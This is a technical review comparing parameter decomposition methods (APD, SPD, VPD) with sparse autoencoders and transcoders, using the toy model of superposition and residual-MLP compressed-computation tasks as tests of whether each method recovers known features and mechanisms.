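# Parameter components and sparse dictionary features compared on the same models

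## The two kinds of units and the models they were compared on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, part by part. A network stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, multiplies these vectors by one matrix after another, and predicts the next token. The intermediate vectors, called activations, differ at every token, while the weights stay the same for all inputs. Decomposing a network means writing either its activations or its weights as a combination of many small parts, so that a researcher can study each part by itself and only a few parts matter on any given token.

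Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later blocks take their input from it.

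Most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to study as separate parts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Because these directions can overlap, a network can represent more features than it has neurons. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features occur at once.

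Two families of methods offer other units. Sparse dictionary methods search for directions in the activations, and parameter decomposition splits the weights into components. The two are difficult to compare, mostly because of how their units are defined.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, turns it into a much longer vector $z$ whose entries are mostly zero, and rebuilds $x$ from $z$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

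$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, the unit of a sparse dictionary. A latent's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines how strongly it fires, and the latent adds its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors approximates each $x$.

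An SAE describes what an activation contains, and leaves open how the next block computes with it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that anyone who wants to connect an SAE latent before an MLP to one after it has to go through a very large number of neurons, and that the connection then holds for a single input only. They developed the per-layer transcoder (PLT), which has the same architecture and a different target. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

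$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad TC(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-TC(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second term of the loss penalises the total activation of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Because the transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, the direct influence of one latent on another in a later layer equals the first latent's activation on the given token times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for all inputs, so a researcher can compute it from the trained transcoders' weights without running the model on any text.

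A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses one to replace all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. With $z^{\ell'}$ for the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and biases left out, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,z^{\ell'} .$$

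In a four-layer model, a latent in the first layer therefore has one encoder vector and four decoder vectors. This extra freedom can let a CLT reproduce a model's behaviour through a different pathway. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this in a small Boolean network with a known circuit, where CLTs could rewrite a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts.

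The 2026 comparisons enforce sparsity with BatchTopK instead of a penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, introduced the rule. For a batch of $B$ tokens and a target of $k$ active latents per token, the dictionary keeps the $Bk$ largest activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k=16$, it keeps 16,000 activations. A difficult token may use 40 and an easy one 5, but the average is fixed at 16. After training, a constant threshold replaces the ranking. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* estimates this threshold from the activations that were kept during training. Throughout this literature, L0 means the average number of active units per token.

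### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from a weight matrix $W^l$, where $l$ numbers the matrices of the network, and writes it as

$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\vec U_c^{\,l}(\vec V_c^{\,l})^{\top}+\Delta^l .$$

Each product $\vec U_c\vec V_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of an input $x$ with $\vec V_c$ and multiplies $\vec U_c$ by that number. Researchers call $\vec V_c$ the read direction and $\vec U_c$ the write direction. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to exactly the original matrix.

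The number of subcomponents $C$ may exceed the rank of the matrix. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition, the standard way to split it, yields at most 768 rank-one pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used 3,072 subcomponents for each matrix of this shape in their language model. The extra subcomponents make room for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

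A mechanism may need several subcomponents, possibly from different matrices, which together form a parameter component. After training, Bushnaq and colleagues clustered subcomponents that matter on the same tokens. They seldom used these groups because they found individual subcomponents interpretable enough, so nearly all published comparisons compare latents with subcomponents.

To find which subcomponents the model needs on a given token, the researchers train a second network together with the subcomponents. It predicts a causal importance $g_{t,c}^l$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent $c$ of every matrix $l$ at every token $t$. An importance of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output on that token, and 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, would leave the output the same.

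The training procedure tests these predictions with masks, which are multipliers on the subcomponents:

$$m_{t,c}^l=g_{t,c}^l+(1-g_{t,c}^l)\,r_{t,c}^l,\qquad r_{t,c}^l\in[0,1].$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0.3 can have any strength between 0.3 and 1, and one with importance 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1. The remainder $\Delta^l$ also receives a mask and counts as unimportant by definition. The masked pieces add up to a new matrix that replaces $W^l$ and differs at each token. The model must then give nearly its original output for every choice of the numbers $r$, since otherwise two pieces that cancel each other could both be counted as unimportant. The error is usually measured with the KL divergence, which is larger the more one probability distribution differs from another.

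### From APD to VPD

Three versions of the method appeared within about fifteen months. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025) learned components that were each as large as the whole network, ranked them on every input by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, and ran the network again with only the top $k$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD used a lot of memory, relied on unreliable gradient estimates, required the researcher to know $k$ in advance, and gave correct results only in a narrow range of settings. The method it introduced (SPD, June 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents and the gradient estimates with learned causal importances, and drew the masks at random between $g$ and 1. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) kept all of this and added masks optimised to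 do the most damage, along with a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. It also replaced SPD's tiny importance predictors, one per subcomponent, with a single transformer. The VPD paper is dated April 2026. Goodfire, the interpretability company where its core authors work, published it on its website on 5 May 2026, and the arXiv version followed in October 2026.

VPD's training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

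- Adversarial reconstruction (coefficient 0.5) measures the output error under the most damaging masks that an optimiser can find in a few steps of gradient ascent. Its purpose is mechanistic faithfulness: the pieces marked as unneeded should be unneeded even in the worst case.
- Stochastic reconstruction (0.5) measures the same error under random masks. It looks after the average case, and it keeps training from stalling early on.
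- Importance minimality ($2\times10^{-4}$) adds up $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents, so that as few as possible count as necessary on each token. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, and the smaller it gets, the closer the sum comes to a plain count of the subcomponents in use.
- Frequency minimality ($1\times10^{-4}$) pushes towards simple subcomponents by charging extra for those that are important on many tokens.
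- The Delta-L2 penalty ($10^7$) is the mean squared entry of the remainders $\Delta^l$. It makes the subcomponents themselves, without the remainder, add up to the original weights.

The coefficients reveal little about relative influence, because the raw terms differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

Suppose one subcomponent serves two unrelated circuits and has importance 1 on 1,000 tokens of a batch, 500 for each circuit. The importance minimality penalty is the same whether this subcomponent stays whole or splits into two, one for each circuit. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's count by $\log_2(1+\text{count})$, which gives about 9,967 for the single subcomponent and 8,969 for the pair before averaging over the batch, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this fault in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in two unrelated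 computations depending on the sign of its input.

### An approximate function and a piece of the weights

A transcoder latent is part of a new function fitted to the activations. The transcoder's hidden layer is usually much wider than the MLP it imitates, and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things the MLP could not. It may therefore match the MLP's outputs through a different computation. A subcomponent is a piece of the model's own weights, and any selection of subcomponents, at any mask strength, gives a set of weights that the original architecture could hold. This difference complicates every comparison between the two families. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as the main argument for their approach.

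The argument is good but incomplete. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) observe in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Their paper proposes ASPD, a hybrid that learns activation features and weight components together. All of these splits consist of actual weights, but most of them would explain nothing. The training loss selects one, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that they are not confident their choice of loss terms is the best. There is also still an approximation, because although the full sum of pieces is exact, the few pieces used on a given token reproduce the output only roughly.

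One advantage of transcoders is that a PLT latent spans the entire MLP, from input to output, and so bypasses the neurons. Each subcomponent is confined to one matrix, so the original neurons and their nonlinearity remain between the input and output subcomponents. The VPD paper concedes that its graphs of influence between subcomponents show how strongly one affects another but not the function that connects them.

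The methods' units differ in size and in how much of an MLP each one covers, so an L0 of 16 doesn't mean the same thing in each method. In the 67-million-parameter model of the VPD paper, a PLT latent consists of two vectors of 768 numbers, for a total of 1,536. An MLP subcomponent has one vector of 768 and one of 3,072, for a total of 3,840. A first-layer CLT latent also has 3,840, in one encoder vector and four decoder vectors. One PLT latent covers a path through both matrices of an MLP, while a parameter decomposition needs at least one subcomponent from each matrix.

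The two families also differ in how they determine which units are active. A transcoder's encoder works from the input at a single token, as does a CLT's encoder at its own layer. VPD's importance network is an eight-layer transformer attached to a four-layer model. It takes in the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once, across the whole sequence, including later tokens. This extra information could make VPD's sparsity figures look better than they should, although the random and adversarial masks limit how far the importance network can exploit it.

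Finally, transcoders normally train on the output of one layer, while VPD trains on the output of the whole model. Some of the tests therefore include transcoders trained end to end, which removes this difference.

### The studies

PLTs, CLTs and VPD have been compared directly on one model, a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD decomposed 24 attention and MLP matrices, six per layer, into 38,912 subcomponents. The transcoders replaced only the MLPs, so the reconstruction comparison excludes attention. Bart Bussmann, who co-invented BatchTopK and co-wrote the VPD paper, trained the baseline transcoders.

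The 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues compares VPD with a kind of transcoder on three larger models. Its PD Transcoder imitates a single weight matrix instead of an MLP. Ignoring biases, each latent takes the dot product of the input with its encoder vector and, when active, outputs its decoder vector scaled by the result, as a masked subcomponent does. The remaining difference between the two families is the requirement that the subcomponents add up to the original matrix, and ASPD's loss has no term for that. VPD, the proposed method in the first comparison, is a baseline in this one.

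No neutral party has run either comparison. The same pattern occurs within the family of sparse dictionary methods. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, they chose a learning rate by a search on transcoders and used it for both, and they acknowledge that it may not have suited the SAEs.

The table covers a selection of studies. Three of the five trained only one family, and their results bear on the comparison indirectly.

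| Study | Models | Methods trained | Families trained | Yardsticks | Method proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | SAE, PLT | Sparse dictionaries only | Prediction loss against L0; blind human rating of latents | PLT, the authors' own |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, SPD paper | Toy models with known mechanisms | APD, SPD | Parameter decomposition only | Recovery of the known mechanisms | SPD, the authors' own |
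| *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* | Boolean toy model; preliminary evidence from language models | PLT, CLT | Sparse dictionaries only | Agreement with the known circuit; agreement between PLT and CLT | None; a critique of CLTs |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD paper | Four-layer language model, 67 million parameters | VPD, PLT, CLT | Both | CE degradation against sparsity; intruder detection; alive units against dictionary size; similarity across random seeds | VPD, the authors' own |
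| Cao and colleagues | One matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B | ASPD, PD Transcoder, VPD, VPD with an added local loss | Both, with a single-matrix transcoder as the only dictionary under test | Intruder detection; overlap between units; match in meaning with a separate SAE; precision of weight edits | ASPD and PD Transcoder, both the authors' own |

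## Recovering known features in the toy model of superposition

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model in advance, so researchers can't check directly whether a method has found it. They can check this in small networks trained on synthetic data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-studied example of such a network to find out how and when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

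### The model and its correct decomposition

The toy model of superposition squeezes a list of $m_2$ inputs into a smaller number $m_1$ of hidden dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$\hat{x}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $m_1$ rows and $m_2$ columns, and $b$ is a vector of biases. Each input stands for one feature. On any example most inputs are zero, and the active ones take random values between 0 and 1. Column $j$ of $W$ is the direction that represents input $j$ in the hidden space. There are more columns than dimensions, so the columns can't all be perpendicular, and an active input also affects the outputs at other positions, which is called interference.

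With five inputs and two hidden dimensions, the columns of $W$ can form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If each column has length 1, the dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them. When input 1 is 1 and the rest are zero, the hidden vector is the first column. Multiplying it by $W^{\top}$ gives about 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the two neighbours' outputs to zero. The bias also lowers the first output to 0.69, but slightly longer columns can correct this.

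Interference is worse when two inputs are active. If inputs 1 and 3 are both 1, their columns add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along column 2. Before the bias, the outputs are 0.19 for each active input and 0.62 for input 2, which is inactive. These errors add little to the training loss only because such examples are rare in the training data.

For parameter decomposition, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced APD, take the correct answer to be one matrix per input:

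$$Z^{(c)}=W_{:,c}\,e_c^{\top}.$$

Here $W_{:,c}$ is column $c$ of $W$, and $e_c$ is a vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Each $Z^{(c)}$ keeps column $c$ of $W$ and sets the rest to zero. These matrices have rank one and add up to $W$. When only input $c$ is active, $Z^{(c)}$ alone gives almost the same output as $W$. In the pentagon case, singular value decomposition would give only two rank-one matrices.

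An SAE trained on the hidden activations receives only the two numbers in $Wx$. When one input is active, they give a point on one of five rays from the origin, so the SAE should learn five latents whose decoder vectors point to the corners of the pentagon. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this result, because four latents that point both ways along any two perpendicular lines can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. Those four latents usually require two to be active per point, while the correct dictionary requires only one, so the SAE needs sparsity pressure to recover the pentagon.

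### Results for APD and SPD

The APD and SPD papers measure recovery with the same two scores. Let $P_c$ be the $c$-th piece of the decomposition and $P_{c,:,j}$ its $j$-th column. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares directions, and the mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares sizes:

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac{1}{m_2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_2}\max_c\,\cos\big(P_{c,:,j},\,W_{:,j}\big),\qquad \text{ML2R}=\frac{1}{m_2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_2}\frac{\lVert P_{c(j),:,j}\rVert_2}{\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2}.$$

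MMCS matches each column $j$ of $W$ to the piece $c(j)$ whose corresponding column is most similar in direction. ML2R divides the length of that piece's column by the length of the true column. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

Leaving $W$ undecomposed also gives perfect scores, because a single piece equal to $W$ matches every column in direction and length. APD's components can have any rank, so its scores are informative only alongside its simplicity penalty and the plots of the individual components, which show one column each. The scores are a stricter test for SPD, whose subcomponents are rank-one. All columns of a rank-one matrix lie along a single line, and no two of the pentagon's five columns share a line, so five perfect matches require at least five subcomponents.

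| Model | APD, direction | APD, size | SPD, direction | SPD, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, extra hidden layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, extra hidden layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the two plain models, but its columns were about 11% too short in the small one and 6.5% too short in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that two of APD's losses conflict. One trains the few selected components to reproduce the network's output, while the simplicity loss shrinks those components' singular values by penalising their size. Interference may add to the problem. The components have to match the network's actual output, including mistakes like the 0.62 on an inactive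 input, and each one can reduce its error by including a little of its neighbours' columns. APD solved the five-input case only after the researchers calculated attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original network, a change that didn't help in other settings.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the near absence of shrinkage to the fact that SPD doesn't penalize the size of its subcomponents. Its sparsity penalty acts on the causal importances, and an importance slightly below 1 does little harm. The number of subcomponents needed also did not have to be specified in advance. In the five-input model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. Five took one column each, and the other 15 ended up close to zero.

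A third method that works on parameters gave a less accurate result. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split a five-input model into five rank-one parts, one per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. They set the number of parts themselves. They expect smaller errors in larger networks, which have more room for parts that hardly interfere with each other, and the error was lower in their next toy model, which had more dimensions.

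The extra hidden layer in the last two rows of the table is an identity matrix between $W$ and $W^{\top}$. Bushnaq and colleagues added it to test for feature splitting, the tendency of larger sparse dictionaries to divide the same content into finer latents. SPD returned five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the two-dimensional identity matrix. In the larger model, it returned 40 and 10. A rank-two matrix needs exactly two rank-one pieces, and more wouldn't improve the loss. APD failed to find the correct mechanisms here.

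According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a transcoder fitted to such a linear layer could keep improving its loss by adding finer latents. This is plausible, but they didn't train one to check. The expected answer also favours parameter decomposition here. A transcoder with five latents, one per feature, could describe the identity layer with a single active unit on most examples, while SPD's two subcomponents are active on practically every input. The transcoder would be scored as wrong because the expected answer has two pieces, although it would correctly describe which features pass through the layer.

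### Results for sparse dictionaries

No published study appears to have trained a sparse dictionary and a parameter decomposition on the same instance of this model and scored both against the ground truth. The existing SAE results come from other instances and close variants and use different metrics, so comparing them with the table above can't show which method performs better.

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022), an interim report, showed that SAEs can recover the true features behind toy data of this general kind. The APD and SPD papers took their direction score from this report, so the score would suit a test of both SAEs and parameter decomposition.

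Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, worked with the toy model itself. They trained 100 instances with 20 inputs and 5 hidden dimensions, at sparsity levels from almost none to almost total, and fitted an SAE with 40 latents to each. From the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each latent accounts for, they calculated an effective number of features,

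$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

which equals 4 if four latents have equal shares and is lower if one of them dominates. Across the 100 models, this number had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value that the researchers calculated directly from $W$. The agreement got worse when the sparsity penalty was extreme or the dictionary very large. This is good evidence that SAEs can pick up how many features a network represents, but $F$ doesn't depend on the directions of the latents, and an SAE can have the right number of latents pointing the wrong way.

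Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found that SAEs can learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Their toy model had four inputs and two hidden dimensions. The inputs formed two pairs, such as two colours and two shapes, and each example combined one member of each pair. The network represented the two colours as opposite directions along one line and the two shapes as opposite directions along a perpendicular line. SAEs trained on the hidden activations mostly learned the diagonals between these lines, with one latent for "green circle" instead of one for "green" and one for "circle". Changing the learning rate or penalty strength did not reliably fix this, and neither did adding a loss term on the similarity between latents.

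The sparsity penalty explains much of why the SAEs learned diagonals instead of the true directions. If a colour and a shape are both active with value 1, the hidden vector has length 1.41, so a single diagonal latent can represent it with an activation of 1.41. Two correct latents need a total activation of 2. Anders and colleagues were surprised that the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the two values varied independently. But the diagonals still have the lower average total activation if both values are uniform between 0 and 1, at 0.94 compared with 1.00 for the true directions.

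When 75% of the examples had just one active input, more SAEs found the true features, but still not consistently. The same calculation now favours the true directions (0.63 compared with 0.77), so the penalty can't account for all the remaining failures. Some of the SAEs may have been stuck in poor solutions.

A commenter on Anders and colleagues' post raised the more basic objection that the hidden activations contain no trace of the basis the researchers happened to choose. If colours and shapes always occur together, "green circle" is arguably as natural a unit as "green", and Anders and colleagues accept this for their simplest data. The objection is much weaker when single colours and shapes also occur, because those examples lie along the directions of the true features.

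The theoretical results are similarly mixed. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove under certain assumptions that the transpose of $W$ is an optimal SAE encoder, and that it recovers the features fully only when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. In one of their examples, three features form a triangle in two dimensions and have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The SAE is only partly responsible for the error, because the three columns of $W$ add up to zero. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore give the same hidden vector, and no method that uses only this vector could tell the two cases apart.

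The proofs assume that no two columns of $W$ have a positive dot product, which rules out the pentagon, whose neighbouring columns have a dot product of 0.31. They also leave out the sparsity penalty. Without it, the claim that the solution is unique seems to fail for a model like the one with colours and shapes, because the diagonal latents reconstruct the hidden vectors as well as the true ones. The paper's experiment is more convincing. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden activations of a toy model with 200 inputs and 20 dimensions, and the average number of true features that activated the same latent fell clearly as the inputs became sparser.

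A wrong sparsity target can make an SAE learn wrong features even without superposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated synthetic activations from 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. An average of 11 features were active at once. BatchTopK SAEs recovered all the true directions when L0 was 11. When L0 was 5, every latent mixed in features that were positively or negatively correlated with its own. When L0 was 18, many latents were still correct, but others were meaningless mixtures.

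Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built the correct SAE by hand and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the incorrect SAE that training produced. In a smaller test with five features, they initialised an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. So when the L0 target is too low, a dictionary with worse features can have a lower reconstruction error. APD has a similar weakness in its preset $k$.

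### Why the test separates the two families only weakly

If both methods succeed on the pentagon, they give essentially the same answer. Braun and colleagues point out that their components imply a set of directions in the hidden space, the columns of $W$, although the method never decomposes activations. The decoder vectors of a perfect SAE are the same five directions. The toy model only stores its inputs and reads them back, so knowing its features is almost the same as knowing its mechanisms.

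SPD and an SAE on the hidden layer receive different information. SPD predicts the importance of each subcomponent from the dot product of its read direction with the input of its matrix. For $W$, that input is $x$, where every feature has a separate entry, so a subcomponent with read direction $e_1$ receives the exact value of input 1. The SAE receives $Wx$, in which inputs 1 and 3 together at full strength are indistinguishable from input 2 alone at 0.62. A transcoder that predicts $Wx$ from $x$ would have the same information as SPD and would be a fairer comparison, but there seem to be no published results for one on this model.

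It is also unclear how well parameter decomposition would work on the data that led the SAEs to the wrong features. In the model with colours and shapes, $W$ has rank two, so two subcomponents are enough to rebuild it. If every example contains one colour and one shape, both of these subcomponents are always needed. The correct decomposition has four subcomponents, two of which are needed on each example. SPD's importance penalty is therefore the same for both decompositions, and nothing else in its loss clearly favours the correct one. VPD's additional penalty on frequent use should favour the correct decomposition, since each of its subcomponents is needed only half the time, but this is only a prediction from the loss function.

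A network that computes something with its features would be a harder test, because finding the directions would no longer be enough. The residual MLPs in the APD and SPD papers are networks of this kind. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a related network. The researchers plan to use this network, whose solution is now known, to test APD, SPD and other interpretability methods.

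## Recovering known functions in residual MLPs

The residual MLPs in the APD and SPD papers have to apply a nonlinear function to every input. Braun and colleagues call the task compressed computation because the network seems to compute more functions than it has neurons.

### The task and the expected mechanisms

The smallest of these networks has 100 inputs with values between −1 and 1, and only a few are nonzero on any example. For each input $x_i$, the network should output

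$$y_i=x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i).$$

An input of 0.5 should become 1, and an input of −0.5 should stay at −0.5. A fixed matrix $E$ with 1,000 rows and 100 columns first turns the inputs into a vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Each column $E_i$ is a random vector of length 1 that stands for one input. An MLP with 50 neurons reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and the transpose of $E$ turns the result back into 100 numbers. Leaving out biases, the network computes

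$$\hat y=E^{\top}\big(Ex+W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}Ex)\big).$$

The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP only has to supply $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Braun and colleagues kept $E$ fixed to simplify training and the calculation of a baseline. They made the residual stream wide because random vectors interfere less in a higher-dimensional space.

With 50 neurons, the obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline. It used several neurons for each input, and each neuron worked for several inputs. To describe this sharing, Braun and colleagues calculate every neuron's contribution to the function for input $i$:

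$$\text{contribution}(i)=(E_i^{\top}W_{\text{out}})\odot(W_{\text{in}}E_i).$$

The first factor lists how strongly each neuron affects output $i$, the second lists how strongly input $i$ affects each neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. If input 3 affects a neuron with strength 0.5 and the neuron affects output 3 with strength 0.4, its contribution is 0.2. When input 3 is positive and the other inputs are zero, only neurons that input 3 affects with positive strength fire. The sum of their contributions is the slope of the MLP's response, which should ideally be 1.

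The expected decomposition of $W_{\text{in}}$ has one rank-one piece per input, which reads that input's direction and writes to all the neurons that help process it. Singular value decomposition could return at most 50 pieces here. The right decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$ was less clear. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they originally thought it could be either one piece per input or a single mechanism that carries all the neurons' activations back to the residual stream.

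The deeper versions divide the neurons among two or three MLPs in a row. After training, the function for a single input uses neurons in every layer, so its mechanism needs a piece from each layer's input matrix.

### Results for APD and SPD

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components for the one-layer network, because some components stop responding to any input during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 inputs, and these components used the same neurons as the original network. The components' contributions were too small, as in the toy model of superposition. Braun and colleagues attribute much of this to BatchTopK, which on some batches activates more components than there are active inputs and so spreads one function over several components.

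To test whether the components were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at a time. Removing only components for inactive inputs changed the output slightly, while also removing the components for active inputs caused large errors. However, the errors formed two clusters in both cases, because some components also helped compute the output for a second input. This happened more often in the two-layer network, which they decomposed with 200 components. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers.

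SPD gave cleaner results on all three networks:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Components from the input matrices | Components from the output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP | 100 | 50 | 100, one per input | One, of rank 50 |
| Two MLPs | 100 | 25 in each | 100, one per input, across both layers | One, of rank 50, across both layers |
| Three MLPs | 102 | 17 in each | 102, one per input, across all layers | One, of rank 51, across all layers |

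To get the counts for the deeper networks, Bushnaq and colleagues had to group the subcomponents that were important for the same input, which was easy because they knew the answer. The result therefore shows that SPD finds the right pieces in each layer, but there was still no algorithm for grouping them without that knowledge.

The deeper networks also gave less stable results, which Bushnaq and colleagues say depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large throughout. This did not occur with one or three layers, and the researchers could not explain it.

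APD and SPD decompose $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD split it into 100 components that roughly matched the inputs, whereas SPD returned 50 subcomponents that are all active together and so amount to one rank-50 component. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the SPD result more accurate and attribute the APD result to a poor choice of $k$. Their view is reasonable because SPD reproduces the neuron contributions more closely and its importance values don't mix in secondary inputs. But they use one of the competing methods to decide the correct answer, so this half of the test has no independent ground truth.

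The decomposition also depends on SPD's settings. When the coefficient on the importance penalty was too high, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about one subcomponent per input, much as APD had done. A researcher could notice this mistake without knowing the correct decomposition, because the importance values fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. When the coefficient was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$. That failure might be harder to spot in a network where nobody knows how many subcomponents an input should activate.

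*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same 100 mechanisms for $W_{\text{in}}$, and a variant of the method trained on only three chosen inputs recovered exactly the three mechanisms for those inputs.

### What transcoders would return

No one seems to have published a PLT or CLT run on these networks, but their equations determine much of what a good transcoder would look like.

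Suppose only input $i$ is active and has a positive value $a$. The MLP receives $aE_i$, its neurons take the values $a\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}E_i)$, and its output is

$$a\,W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}E_i).$$

The output points in the same direction and grows in proportion to $a$. A single PLT latent can reproduce it exactly, with an encoder vector that responds only to input $i$ and a decoder vector equal to $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}E_i)$. Such encoder vectors exist because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent. When $a$ is negative, other neurons fire and the output should be close to zero, so a second latent could reproduce any output that remains. A PLT under enough sparsity pressure should therefore learn between 100 and 200 latents, with about one active for each active input.

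This transcoder would find the 100 functions without showing how 50 neurons jointly compute them. It would also make mistakes when several inputs are active. For example, a neuron with weight 0.5 on input 1 and −0.5 on input 2 stays at zero when both inputs are 1, but the latent for input 1 still adds that neuron's usual effect to the output. SPD avoids this problem because its subcomponents feed into the original neurons. A larger transcoder could reduce the error with extra latents for particular pairs of inputs, although the network has no separate mechanism for each pair.

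A transcoder could instead copy the 50 neurons, with one latent for each. It would then be exact for every combination of inputs, but several latents would be active even when only one input is active. Transcoders for language models do copy neurons to some extent. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that latents closely matching a single neuron account for a large share of activations in later layers. On the compressed computation task, however, a strong sparsity target should favour one latent per input.

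The two families would have very different sparsity figures. With a single active input, the PLT would need one latent, while SPD needs 51 subcomponents, one from $W_{\text{in}}$ and all 50 from $W_{\text{out}}$. Counting those 50 as one component reduces SPD's total to 2.

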